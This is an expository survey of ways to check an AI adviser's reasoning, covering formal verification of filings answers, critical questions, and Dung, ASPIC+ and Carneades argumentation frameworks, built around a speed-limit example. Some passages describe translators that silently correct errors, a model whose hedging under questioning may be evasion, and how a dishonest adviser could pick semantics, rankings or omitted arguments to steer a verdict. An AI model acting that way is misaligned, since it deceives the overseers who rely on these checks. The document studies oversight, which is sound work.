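Translation works much better when the text leaves little to interpret. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks numerical answers to questions about company filings, such as "What were Apple's total operating expenses in 2025?" In US filings, each figure has machine-readable tags that record what it measures, its period and its unit. A language model proposes the figures and calculation needed to answer the question, and the program then takes the values from the tags. The program accepts the calculation only if it comes from the question, from sums the company declares, or from a documented definition. If the program can't establish the figures or the calculation, it abstains. Otherwise, Z3 compares the result with the answer being checked.

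Hall and colleagues tested this on 600 questions from the filings of 28 companies. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them, 92 of the answers that VeriFin judged were wrong. VeriFin accepted none of these wrong answers, while other automated methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them. Kekatos and colleagues report 600 incorrect claims, but 600 was the number of questions. VeriFin also accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of 18 tests, which combined six answering models with three sets of questions.

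VeriFin rejected 46 correct answers from Claude Haiku, about one in eleven. Across the tests, some of these rejections came from misreadings like those in the contract study. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer about 2025 against figures for 2026. The 600 questions also suited the method, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same declared sums that VeriFin uses. VeriFin abstained on 80 of Claude Haiku's answers to 403 questions from another collection.

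Misreadings caused false rejections but no false acceptances, probably because the answers were numbers. If VeriFin uses the wrong year, it computes a wrong figure, and a wrong answer passes only if it matches that figure to the last reported digit. A contract question has only three possible labels, so a wrong formula can easily produce the same label as a wrong answer. Most arguments about policy or ethics have the same problem because they also have few possible conclusions.

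### Do people agree on the translation?

Wang and colleagues also measured agreement between two annotators. Both had training in formal reasoning and worked from written guidelines, and they gave the same label to 81% of the examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators disagreed mainly about whether a passage entailed a statement or left it open, and a logician settled those cases.

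This is agreement about verdicts, which is easier to reach than agreement about formulas. Two lawyers could agree that the council's rule forbids driving at 50 past a hospital at midnight, yet write formulas that give different answers about driving at 50 past a school at noon.

Experts also make mistakes when they write the formulas. FOLIO is a standard test set in which specialists translated about 3,800 English sentences into logic, and its makers used a theorem prover to confirm that the formulas gave the intended conclusions. Brunello and colleagues report that later checks of part of FOLIO found a high rate of ambiguous or incorrect formulas, enough to distort the scores of models tested on it. The prover missed these formulas because incorrect formulas can still give the intended conclusion.

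### Defences against mistranslation

One common defence is back-translation, in which a model translates the formulas back into English so that someone can compare the result with the original. This lets an overseer who knows no logic read the formulas, and it exposed the overgeneral premise in the abortion example. But back-translation can miss a mistake that a symbol's name hides. The ambiguous symbol in the Desert Bank example would come back as "bank", and the English would look correct. The model may also infer the intended meaning and restore a detail that the formula had lost.

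Ni and colleagues built a system that drafts several plans for encoding a problem, writes a program from each and takes a majority vote. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4 reached 78% accuracy this way, against 53% for the best earlier system that relied on translation alone. Before the vote, the system discards any program that yields no answer or more than one. This filter suits an exam, where exactly one option is right. But a contested question may have several defensible answers, and if a rule is ambiguous, the filter could discard the programs that reveal the ambiguity. The vote also can't correct a misreading that most of the programs share.

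Disagreement between translations may be more useful to an overseer than the vote. Brunello and colleagues describe a system that compares two candidate formulas and, if they differ in meaning, uses a solver to find a case where they give different results. A language model then chooses between the formulas, but a person could do this instead. For the road rule, the solver might produce the case of a driver doing 40 past a school at noon, and the council could say, without reading any logic, whether it meant to forbid that. The method can't detect an error that both formulas share.

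Researchers can also test a translator on cases where they know what should happen. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took steps from mathematical reasoning that people had checked, altered each one to make it false, and gave both versions to eight systems that translate mathematics into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step should also be false, but many of the systems turned false steps into provable statements. One step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a correct 45 to 51. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise could never be true and any conclusion followed from it, including the false one.

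All four models trained specifically for this kind of translation often corrected errors silently, and the ones that translated correct steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often. A plausible explanation is that specialist models are trained mostly on true statements and learn to produce provable ones. Silent corrections would hide the errors in an AI's reasoning that an overseer is looking for.

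The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness. As Cornish and colleagues note, a useless translator could pass by turning every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1". The test also requires steps whose errors nobody disputes, and these are harder to produce for an argument about whether a speed limit is worth the extra travel time.

A correct translation of the premises and conclusion doesn't show that the author's reasoning was good, because a solver may reach the conclusion by a different route. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, give the example of Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Lean accepts a short proof that flips the triangle over, which is unrelated to Euclid's argument by contradiction. They built a system that matches each of Euclid's sentences to a formal step, and it found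 at least 52 gaps in the proofs of his first three books and their translation. They argue that complete faithfulness is impossible here, since a formal proof must fill the gaps Euclid left. Their method also needs human experts to confirm that the individual steps match.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving people less to check. When a solver finds that a passage leaves a question open, it can also search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it. A lawyer would then only have to decide whether to accept those assumptions, for example that speech counts as disclosure. They have not tested this, and it depends on the rest of the formulas being right. But lawyers would be answering a question about law, which they are much better placed to answer than one about logic.

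### Sound claims that mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) raise an objection in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that would apply even if every translation were perfect. Some fact-checking systems approve a claim if it follows logically from premises they have verified. But readers routinely infer more than a sentence strictly states, and these systems don't check those inferences.

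Suppose a council announces that no child has died on the ring road since it cut the speed limit. The announcement may be true and easy to verify, but most people would take it to mean that the lower limit saved lives. They would be wrong if no child had died there in the previous twenty years either. A formula that captures exactly what the council stated would leave out this misleading implication.

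Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a real limit on formal methods, because catching claims that are technically true but misleading is part of a fact-checker's job. They think the objection is weaker for arithmetic claims like those VeriFin checks, but they seem to underestimate how misleading such claims can be. If injuries drop from ten to eight, a solver would confirm that they fell by 20%, but a resident who reads "injuries fell 20%" will probably imagine a change too large to be due to chance.

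Chan and colleagues propose using language models to look for such cases. Models tend to draw the same unsupported inferences as people, which makes them worse at reasoning but could make them useful for predicting what readers will infer from a claim. For example, a model might predict that residents will read the ring-road announcement as evidence for the new limit. The council could test that prediction by asking some residents, but not by running a solver.

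## Can standard questions expose weak reasoning that logic cannot see?

A solver would reject Argument A as invalid, but it would also reject almost every good argument about roads, medicines or budgets. Informal logic studies how to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones without first turning them into deductions. Its most practical result is a set of standard questions for common kinds of argument, which a person or a program can ask an adviser.

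### What an argument needs

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin compared everyday arguments to court cases and divided them into parts. The table identifies the main ones in the factual half of Argument A.

| Part | Meaning | In Argument A |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the speaker is arguing for | A cut would reduce injuries here |
| Data | The facts the speaker offers | Injuries fell 20% in a similar city after a cut |
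| Warrant | The general rule that links the data to the claim | If injuries fall after a cut in one city, a cut will usually reduce them in similar cities |
| Qualifier | How strongly the speaker makes the claim | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the warrant fails | Unless injuries would have fallen anyway |

The adviser stated only the data and the claim. The warrant is premise 4 from the translation into logic, with "usually" added. Objection B is a rebuttal in Toulmin's sense, although researchers in formal argumentation call it an undercutter and use "rebut" for attacks on a conclusion.

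Toulmin's parts show what to look for in an argument, but not how to judge it. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed three tests in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The premises must be relevant to the conclusion, acceptable (reasonable for the audience to believe) and sufficient to support it. An argument can be valid and fail these tests, or invalid and pass them. "The ring road is private, so the ring road is private" is valid, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will find the premise unacceptable. Argument A is invalid, but its premise is relevant and, if the police figures are good, acceptable. B challenges whether it is sufficient.

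### Two schemes and their questions

It is hard to say in general how much support is enough. Douglas Walton made the problem more manageable by cataloguing common patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and listing the ways each one tends to fail. The standard catalogue, which he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008, has about sixty schemes, each with its own critical questions. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, calls these questions "pre-packaged cross-examination".

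An argument from expert opinion has two premises: that a source is an expert in some field, and that the source asserts a claim in that field. The conclusion is that the claim is plausibly true. It has six critical questions:

- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- What exactly did the source assert?
- Is the source personally trustworthy?
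- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence is the assertion based on?

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a friend not to bother with sunscreen today because a Dr. Smith considers it unnecessary in May. The friend could ask whether Dr. Smith knows about skin care, what he actually said, and whether that fits the evidence about the sun in May.

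An argument from correlation to cause has one premise, that two things are correlated, and concludes that one causes the other. The 2008 catalogue gives three questions:

- Is there really a correlation?
- Is there any reason to think that it is more than a coincidence?
- Could some third factor be causing both?

Walton also published a longer list of questions, including whether the causation might run the other way and whether people have merely changed how they define or count something.

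In Argument A, the two things are the lower limit and the fall in injuries. Asking about a third factor leads to Objection B, because an unusually bad year could have prompted the council to act and also made a fall the following year likely. The question of whether there is a correlation at all is also hard for the adviser to answer, since one city before and after one change is very little evidence.

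This scheme covers only one of the argument's three steps. The step from that city to this one is an argument from analogy. The step from "this would reduce injuries" to "cut the limit" is practical reasoning, and its standard questions include whether the action has bad side effects or conflicts with other goals. An adviser who has to answer those questions would probably mention residents' time, so Objection D could come up even without a resident to raise it. But a general list can't include every detail that matters in a particular case, such as whether the comparison roads in Reply C had also just had a bad year.

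### Are these just deductions with a missing premise?

Some philosophers, including Leo Groarke, have defended deductivism, the view that we should treat every such argument as a deduction with an unstated premise. The best argument for it is that a speaker who thinks some facts support a conclusion must be relying on a link between them. Stating the link gives critics a specific sentence to challenge, rather than a vague feeling that the support is too weak. Each critical question then becomes a premise, such as "no third factor explains the fall". Deductivism allows for uncertainty, because a valid argument can have uncertain premises. It also applies the same exact standard to every subject, whereas nobody has an exact test for "sufficient" support.

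Opponents such as Trudy Govier can reply that adding a premise only moves the judgment to that premise. Suppose one adviser cites a fall in injuries in one city and another cites falls in forty. If each adds the premise "this evidence shows that the cut works", both arguments are valid. The second is still much better, but only because its added premise is more believable, and judging that means asking again whether the evidence is sufficient. The added premise may also be something the speaker never meant. Someone who concludes that a cut would "probably" help hasn't claimed that there is no third factor.

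Both sides would have the adviser look for the same evidence, so for a human critic the dispute is mostly about where to record a doubt. It matters more for a machine checker, because a prover will accept the deductive version however weak the evidence is. With a list of critical questions, a program can at least report which ones have not been answered.

### Why the same words can be sound or fallacious

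A formal fallacy, such as inferring that it is snowing because it is cold, is a mistake whatever the subject. An informal fallacy is usually the misuse of a scheme that is reasonable elsewhere. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, compare two arguments about the climate that have the same form and differ only in whom they cite. Citing a climatologist is reasonable, but citing a talk-show host is the fallacy of appeal to authority. A reader has to know who the person is to tell which argument is fallacious.

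How much evidence is enough also depends on the situation. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), which describes a task in a series of research competitions on argumentation, gives the example of someone who dismisses every Honda because two broke down. Two cars are poor evidence about a whole brand. But if two passengers fell ill after eating the same airline meal, the crew would be right to stop serving it, because waiting for a proper sample could be much worse than wasting some food. Such fallacies occur in online comments, and reviewers have also found them in real safety arguments.

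### Do people agree about schemes, fallacies and quality?

For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants classified the arguments in fifty legal submissions. They agreed only moderately on argument types, with kappas from 0.42 to 0.49. They counted the same number of arguments in only one submission, because one of them consistently divided the text more coarsely. This is a problem for any checker that counts arguments or unanswered questions, since the total depends on who divided up the text.

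An overall score can overstate how well annotators agree about fallacies. Singh and colleagues gave two annotators 183 texts that existing datasets had labelled as free of fallacies. The annotators had to pick out valid arguments, like the one citing the climatologist, that used the same scheme as a known fallacy. Overall kappa was 0.74, but most of the texts were easy to rule out. On the few that either annotator picked out, a separate measure of agreement was only 0.50.

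Singh and colleagues asked three other people whether 72 arguments were valid uses of their scheme. Agreement was 0.74 on a measure similar to kappa, though nearly all the arguments were valid and had already passed a filter. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave journalists and fact-checkers the harder job of deciding whether a given question could undermine an argument. Kappa reached 0.54 after three rounds of work on the guidelines.

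*Label Over Logic?* (2026) also found that cues about an argument's source biased human judgments of fallacies more than those of language models. Some human labels are wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 arguments about the minimum wage on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had disagreed with the annotators, and traced a significant share of the disagreements to annotators' mistakes. Models' scores on such tasks therefore depend partly on the quality of the labels.

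### Can models ask good questions?

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested this directly. Thirteen research teams built systems that wrote three critical questions about each of 34 excerpts, mostly from debates. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. The winning system's questions were useful 67.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines.

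Three of the four best teams gave their models information about argumentation schemes, which tended to make the questions more useful but also more alike. Some failures were unrelated to schemes. For example, in one short excerpt, Hillary Clinton defended her record on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. A model wrote eight questions, half of them with the schemes provided, and a model then chose the best three. In a development test with small models, 59.3% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9% for random choice and 93.5% for perfect choice. So the model had usually written enough useful questions, but the judge selected them only slightly better than chance. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same weakness when they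 asked models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label questions as useful or not. Agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. All these models are far behind today's best, which may choose much better.

### Can models recognise schemes and fallacies?

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collected 46 tasks from earlier research on argumentation and tested eleven models on them. Judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill overall. GPT-4.1, the best model tested, got an F1 score of at most 0.477 on it. Missed cases and false alarms both lower an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

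Ajjour and colleagues also broke down the results of three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mistral 22B. The table gives the highest score among the three on each reasoning task.

| Task | Highest F1 |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two warrants links a reason to a claim | 0.91 |
| Decide whether an argument is a personal attack | 0.87 |
| Name the fallacy, from 13 types | 0.51 |
| Name the scheme, from 7 types | 0.33 |
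| Find and name the fallacies in election debates | 0.13 |

The last score is so low partly because a model had to mark exactly the same stretch of text as the annotators. The low score for schemes is more worrying, because a program that picks the wrong scheme will produce the wrong questions. If it classified Argument A as an appeal to expert opinion, for example, it would produce questions about the adviser's credentials and none about the bad year.

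Higher scores on detecting fallacies can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues suspected that detectors recognise an argument's scheme without noticing whether the speaker has misused it. Ordinary test sets can't reveal this, because they contain hardly any valid arguments with the same schemes as the fallacies, so the researchers had a model write some. A classifier trained on news comments wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid comments in its usual test set, but 58.9% of the new arguments. The researchers also wrote valid arguments on the same topics with different schemes. The classifier nearly always flagged these too, and 85.9% of the time it named the fallacy that matched the new scheme.

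Claude Sonnet 5 did better, wrongly flagging 24.1% of the ordinary comments and 37.6% of the new arguments. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments less often than the ordinary comments. Asking a model to name a fallacy therefore seems to cause part of the problem, by encouraging it to find one. But Sonnet 5 still had a milder form of the same confusion, tending to pick the fallacy that matched the scheme.

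Touché built its 2026 test to avoid the gap that Singh and colleagues found, by choosing valid arguments that resembled fallacies. The best system scored 0.807 at telling the two apart (Touché, 2026). Another system scored 0.957 on a second version of the texts, but a person or program that knew the correct labels had rewritten them to make the reasoning more explicit. In the Honda example, the rewrite added that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs", an obvious clue that an AI adviser with a weak argument is unlikely to give. A simple program that checked only which words appeared scored 0.884 on the rewritten texts, higher than any system scored on the originals.

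### An answer to every question

Once someone has identified the schemes and matched each reply to a question, a program can check exactly whether any question lacks a reply. *TRACE* computes a score by dividing the number of critical questions answered by the number that apply. An overseer could refuse to read any recommendation that scored below 100%. This rule would catch an adviser who had never considered a third factor, but the speed-limit exchange would pass on that point because Reply C addresses it, even if C is a bad answer.

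*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) had nine language models resolve 200 moral dilemmas, then put to each model the critical questions that fitted its own argument. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the replies on relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. Most failures were on sufficiency, and fewer than 0.5% of any model's replies failed on relevance. A program that checked only whether the replies were on topic would therefore have passed nearly all of them.

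The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases about whether a defence had failed somewhere, and people settled the rest. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since about 18% of defences failed and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges still caught some definite faults, including 144 cases of self-contradiction.

The defences that scored badly on sufficiency contained more hedging. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed 54.8% of the time compared with 1.0% for GPT-5.4, often qualified its position under questioning. Henselmans and colleagues think this looks more like evasion than principled concession, but they acknowledge that their scoring can't show whether a qualification is justified. If the speed-limit adviser, when asked about residents' time, replied that the cut was worth making only on roads near schools, the score might fall even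 though the advice had improved.

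## How can a machine decide which arguments survive their objections?

A stricter test than counting answered questions would check whether an answer such as Reply C survives the objections to it, and whether those objections survive objections of their own. Researchers in formal argumentation have exact rules for deciding which arguments survive, and a computer can apply them without understanding the arguments.

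Most of their work builds on a framework that Dung (1995) defined in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Dung wanted to make precise the old idea that whoever has the last word wins. The framework leaves out what the arguments mean, so the computer works only with a graph of points and arrows.

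### The speed-limit exchange as a graph

In the speed-limit exchange, C attacks B and B attacks A. A and D attack each other, because A concludes that the city should cut the limit and D that it should not. Dung's main definitions are:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks a member.
- A conflict-free set is **admissible** if it defends all its members, which means that it attacks everything that attacks them.
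- The **grounded extension** starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those that they defend, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

For example, {A, C} is admissible because C attacks B and A itself attacks D. {A} is not, because nothing in it answers B.

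Nothing attacks C, and C defends A by attacking B. But A and D also attack each other, and C attacks neither, so the grounded extension is {C}. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {C, D}, and both are also stable. A cautious program would accept C, reject B, and leave A and D undecided.

An overseer learns from this that someone has answered the objection about the bad year and that nobody has challenged that answer. The overseer still can't tell from the graph whether fewer injuries are worth longer journeys.

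The overseer can also delete an argument and run the program again. Without C, B defeats A, which was D's only attacker, so the grounded extension becomes {B, D}. Removing C changes the result to keeping the old limit, so C is the argument to investigate.

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains such verdicts as a discussion between a proponent and an opponent. If the user asks about A, the proponent claims that A has to be the case. The opponent suggests that B could be the case, and the proponent answers with C. The opponent has no objection to C, so it withdraws B and tries D. The proponent can answer D only with A, and repeating an argument ends the game, so the opponent wins. The proponent can guarantee a win for every argument in the grounded extension and for no others.

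### When the definitions disagree

Suppose two more people, E and F, join the exchange. Both argue that journeys will take no longer, E because most drivers will ignore the new limit, and F because most drivers will obey it and traffic will flow more smoothly. E and F attack each other, and both attack D.

The preferred extensions are now {A, C, E} and {A, C, F}. A is in both, so an overseer who accepts whatever they have in common would cut the limit. But the grounded extension is still {C}, because neither E nor F can defeat D while the dispute between them is open. It seems odd to keep worrying about D when it fails on either view of how drivers behave, but a cautious overseer may not want to rely on two arguments that can't both be right.

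The graph is also missing an attack. A limit that drivers ignore won't prevent many injuries, so E should attack A as well. With that attack added, the preferred extensions become {C, E} and {A, C, F}, and A is no longer in both. A program given only the graph can't detect that the attack was missing.

Another problem with stable extensions is that some graphs have none. This happens if someone adds an argument that attacks itself and has no other links, because a conflict-free set can't include this argument or attack it. A program that accepts whatever is in every stable extension will then accept everything, including both A and D, because there is no stable extension to leave anything out. Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen give a five-argument example of this in *ICCMA 2023*. Dung argued that a graph with no stable extension can still represent a sensible problem, so the lack of one doesn't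 prove that someone made a mistake. Researchers are still working out when the choice between stable and preferred extensions makes no difference, as in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026).

### Looking inside the arguments

The ASPIC+ framework builds the graph from the contents of the arguments. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2013) explain that users supply premises and two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. A defeasible rule, such as "witnesses usually tell the truth", only creates a presumption. The speed-limit exchange needs six defeasible steps.

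| Step | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Injuries fell in a similar city after a cut | A cut would reduce injuries here |
| A2 | A cut would reduce injuries here | Cut the limit |
| B1 | That city acted after an unusually bad year | Injuries there would have fallen anyway |
| B2 | Injuries there would have fallen anyway | Step A1 does not apply |
| C1 | Similar roads without the cut saw no fall | Injuries there would not have fallen anyway |
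| D1 | The cut costs residents time | Do not cut the limit |

An attack can undermine a premise, for instance by showing that the police changed how they record injuries. It can also rebut the conclusion of a defeasible step, as D1 does to A2, or undercut the step itself. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, illustrate undercutting with someone who thinks an object is red because it looks red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object gives them no evidence that it isn't red, but it means the object's appearance is no longer a reason to think it is. B likewise leaves open whether a cut would help, but removes one city's experience as a reason to think so.

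In this version, B1 and C1 contradict each other, so each attacks the other, whereas in the simple graph the arrow ran only from C to B. In ASPIC+, a rebuttal fails if the attacker is strictly weaker than its target. To get the simple graph's one-way attack, the user must therefore rank C1 above B1. That ranking is reasonable, because C1 reports what happened on similar roads while B1 relies on a general tendency, but it is a judgment that the simple graph left implicit.

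With this ranking, the grounded extension contains C1 and A1, the claim that a cut would reduce injuries here. Only A2 and D1 remain in dispute. This result is more useful to an overseer than the earlier {C}, which treated A as a single unit and so left all of it undecided. Without the ranking, the grounded extension contains none of the six steps.

Undercutters succeed regardless of rankings, unless something defeats them. Critical questions fit into the graph because Modgil and Prakken treat each one as a pointer to a possible counterargument. Asking whether a witness really said something points to an attack on a premise, and asking whether the witness is honest points to an undercutter.

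### Which argument is stronger?

To settle the dispute between A2 and D1, someone has to rank fewer injuries against shorter journeys. That ranking may not be enough, because there are two common ways to turn a ranking of rules into a ranking of arguments. The last-link principle compares only the final defeasible steps, while the weakest-link principle compares all the uncertain parts, including the premises.

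Suppose the council ranks A2 above D1 but ranks A1, the inference from one city to another, below both. It is also less confident in the other city's injury figures than in the claim that a lower limit costs time. Under the last-link principle, A2 beats D1, so the council should cut the limit. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument for cutting the limit is only as strong as A1 and the injury figures, so D wins.

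Modgil and Prakken give two examples with this structure. In the first, a library may deny access to people who misbehave, and snoring counts as misbehaving, but another rule lets professors keep their access. Many people would say that only the ranking of the two access rules matters when a professor snores, which favours last link. In the second, someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish and so probably likes whisky, but people who love fitness probably don't. Here the doubt about each step should carry through to the conclusion, which favours weakest link. They suggest last link for legal and moral rules and weakest link for factual reasoning. Argument A has a factual step followed by a step about what the city ought to do, so this advice doesn't settle which principle to use.

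### Married bachelors

A system of this kind should at least avoid contradicting itself, but several published systems did not. Caminada and Amgoud describe a man called John who wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Two strict rules say that a married man has a wife and a bachelor doesn't. The arguments "John has a wife" and "John has no wife" attack each other, but nothing attacks "John is married" or "John is a bachelor", so the system accepts that he is both married and a bachelor.

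They proposed three conditions that a sensible system should meet:

- It never accepts two statements that directly contradict each other.
- If it accepts some statements, it also accepts whatever follows from them by strict rules.
- No contradiction follows by strict rules from what it accepts.

The main repair is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule, such as "if John has no wife, he is not married". The argument that John is a bachelor then leads to an attack on the claim that he is married, and vice versa. This is enough for the grounded extension, but for preferred extensions the system must also restrict rebuttals to conclusions reached by a defeasible step. Adding all of classical logic would go too far, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. A program could then combine two people's opposing views about John to attack an unrelated argument about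 road safety.

Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, show that their framework meets such conditions under some assumptions. Broadly, the strict rules must include their reversals, the premises that nobody may question must be consistent, and the ranking must be reasonable, which means, for example, that it can't run in a circle. These guarantees are worthwhile, but they concern only whether the accepted conclusions fit together, so they could all hold for a system that accepts only falsehoods.

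### Who has to prove what?

Courts decide who has to prove a claim and how strong the proof must be. In 2007 Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton published Carneades, a model of argument that lets users make these decisions separately for each claim. The audience, such as a jury or a council, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. The table shows five standards of proof from later work on the model, applied to "cut the limit". It assumes that A weighs 0.6 and D weighs 0.4, and that "clear and convincing" requires a lead of at least 0.3.

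| Standard | What the claim needs | Does "cut the limit" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one usable argument for it | Yes |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Its strongest argument outweighs the strongest one against it | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It also reaches a minimum weight and a minimum lead | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | In addition, every argument against it is very weak | No |
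| Dialectical validity | An argument for it and no usable argument against it | No |

"Do not cut the limit" also passes the scintilla test, so that standard can only show that there is a case to answer.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard of proof. In Carneades, someone who puts forward an argument has to support its ordinary premises, but exceptions count against it only if a critic proves them. Suppose the council finds B and C equally convincing. The same evidence then leaves A usable if "injuries would have fallen anyway" is an exception the critic had to prove, but unusable if "injuries would not have fallen anyway" is an ordinary premise the adviser had to prove. When the adviser is an AI that knows far more about road statistics than any resident, it seems sensible to place the burden of proof on the AI.

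Burdens can also shift during a dispute. In many courts, a defendant only has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Carneades can represent this too but, like ASPIC+, it cannot check whether the standard, the burden or the weights are right.

### How large a graph can a computer handle?

Finding the grounded extension is quick even for large graphs, because the time needed grows only polynomially with their size. Other questions can be much harder. Järvisalo and colleagues report that deciding whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A "yes" answer is still easy to check, because the program can supply an admissible set that contains the argument, and anyone can confirm that the set is admissible by following the arrows. Deciding whether an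 argument is in every preferred extension belongs to a class called Π₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still, and there is no known short proof for its "yes" answers.

In practice, solvers do well. The 2025 competition, described by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, used 322 graphs with at least 100 arguments each and gave solvers 20 minutes per graph. A solver's score was its average time in seconds, with each failure counting as 2,400. On the question about every preferred extension, the best solver scored 127, so it can have failed on at most 17 graphs. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026) lists 14 groups of graphs from the 2023 competition. The graphs had between 100 and 200,161 arguments, and the average was under 3,000 in all but one group.

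Many of these graphs were computer-generated and may not resemble real disputes, which are often small. The ABDA-NL version of Popov v. Hayashi, a court case about who owned a valuable baseball, has 77 arguments and 24 attacks, and the program evaluates it in milliseconds. Problems that start from rules can be harder, because a few rules may generate many arguments. The best solver in that part of the 2025 competition scored 344 on the corresponding question, though the organisers had included problems designed to be difficult.

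Solvers also make mistakes. ICCMA's *Results and Data* reports errors in one solver's results on two of the 2025 tasks. The organisers could catch such errors because they required solvers to supply evidence for many of their answers, such as the admissible set described above, and checked it with a separate program.

Letting a language model calculate the verdict itself would be a bad idea. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks like working out which claims survive, or changing a set of rules so that a particular claim fails. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 45% of the tasks and Qwen3.8 27B 39%. Most models did worse under the weakest-link principle than under last link. By contrast, two independently written ASPIC+ programs gave the same answers in all 11,400 evaluations the researchers compared.

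### Who decides what attacks what?

Two programs that agree on every verdict may both be working from a bad graph. Dung's theory takes the attacks between arguments as given, and Modgil and Prakken acknowledge that it offers no guidance on how to define them. One reply, in *Rationality Postulates*, is that Dung's arguments are abstract rather than atomic, meaning that they have internal structure which the theory sets aside.

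ASPIC+ restores that structure, so a program can find attacks by looking for conclusions that contradict each other. If someone writes a rule that limits prevent injuries only when drivers obey them, the program will find that E attacks A. But a person or a language model still has to write the rule. Users of TOAST, an online tool for ASPIC+, enter the conflicting statements and their own rankings, and choose between last and weakest link. So people still indirectly decide what attacks what. This is an improvement, because a road engineer can judge a general rule about drivers more easily than an unexplained arrow from E to A.

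These choices give a dishonest adviser many ways to get the verdict it wants. With the council's ranking, for example, it could choose last link if it favoured the cut and weakest link if it didn't. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, defend the approach on the ground that people can see the choices and change them. In their example, an AI recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. A doctor adds an argument that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, and the solver recalculates the verdict, which may now be to avoid the drug. ABDA-NL also shows users which conclusions a change would affect before they apply it.

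When the dispute is about semantics or rankings, an overseer can test whether the choice affects the verdict. Most real argument graphs are small enough to try every combination of grounded or preferred extensions, the last-link or weakest-link principle, and a few plausible rankings. If every combination gives the same verdict, the overseer doesn't need to decide which one is right. Otherwise, the overseer can see which choices change the verdict and think about those.

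That reply is much weaker when the problem is a missing argument. Without D, the grounded extension is {A, C} and the program accepts the cut under every semantics. The doctor in the earlier example could correct the AI only because she already knew about the patient's condition. Vasileiou and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest alternatives that people overlook, which would help if the system making the suggestions had no stake in the result.

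Adding arguments can distort the verdict just as badly. Suppose someone claims, without evidence, that the council resurfaced the comparison roads that year, and enters this as an attack on C. If nobody replies, the claim defeats C, B defeats A, and the program accepts D. Dung's rules accept any argument that nobody has attacked, however bad it is. The overseer can partly guard against this by imposing a burden of proof, so that an objection doesn't count until whoever makes it has produced some evidence.

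## Where have hand-built argumentation systems been put to work?

People had to write all the rules or arguments a solver needs until language models could draft them. Few of the resulting systems have gone into regular use. Scheffers observed in August 2026, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, that they remain uncommon in legal and forensic practice despite decades of theory. The main exception is a tool on the Dutch police website for people who think an online trader has cheated them.

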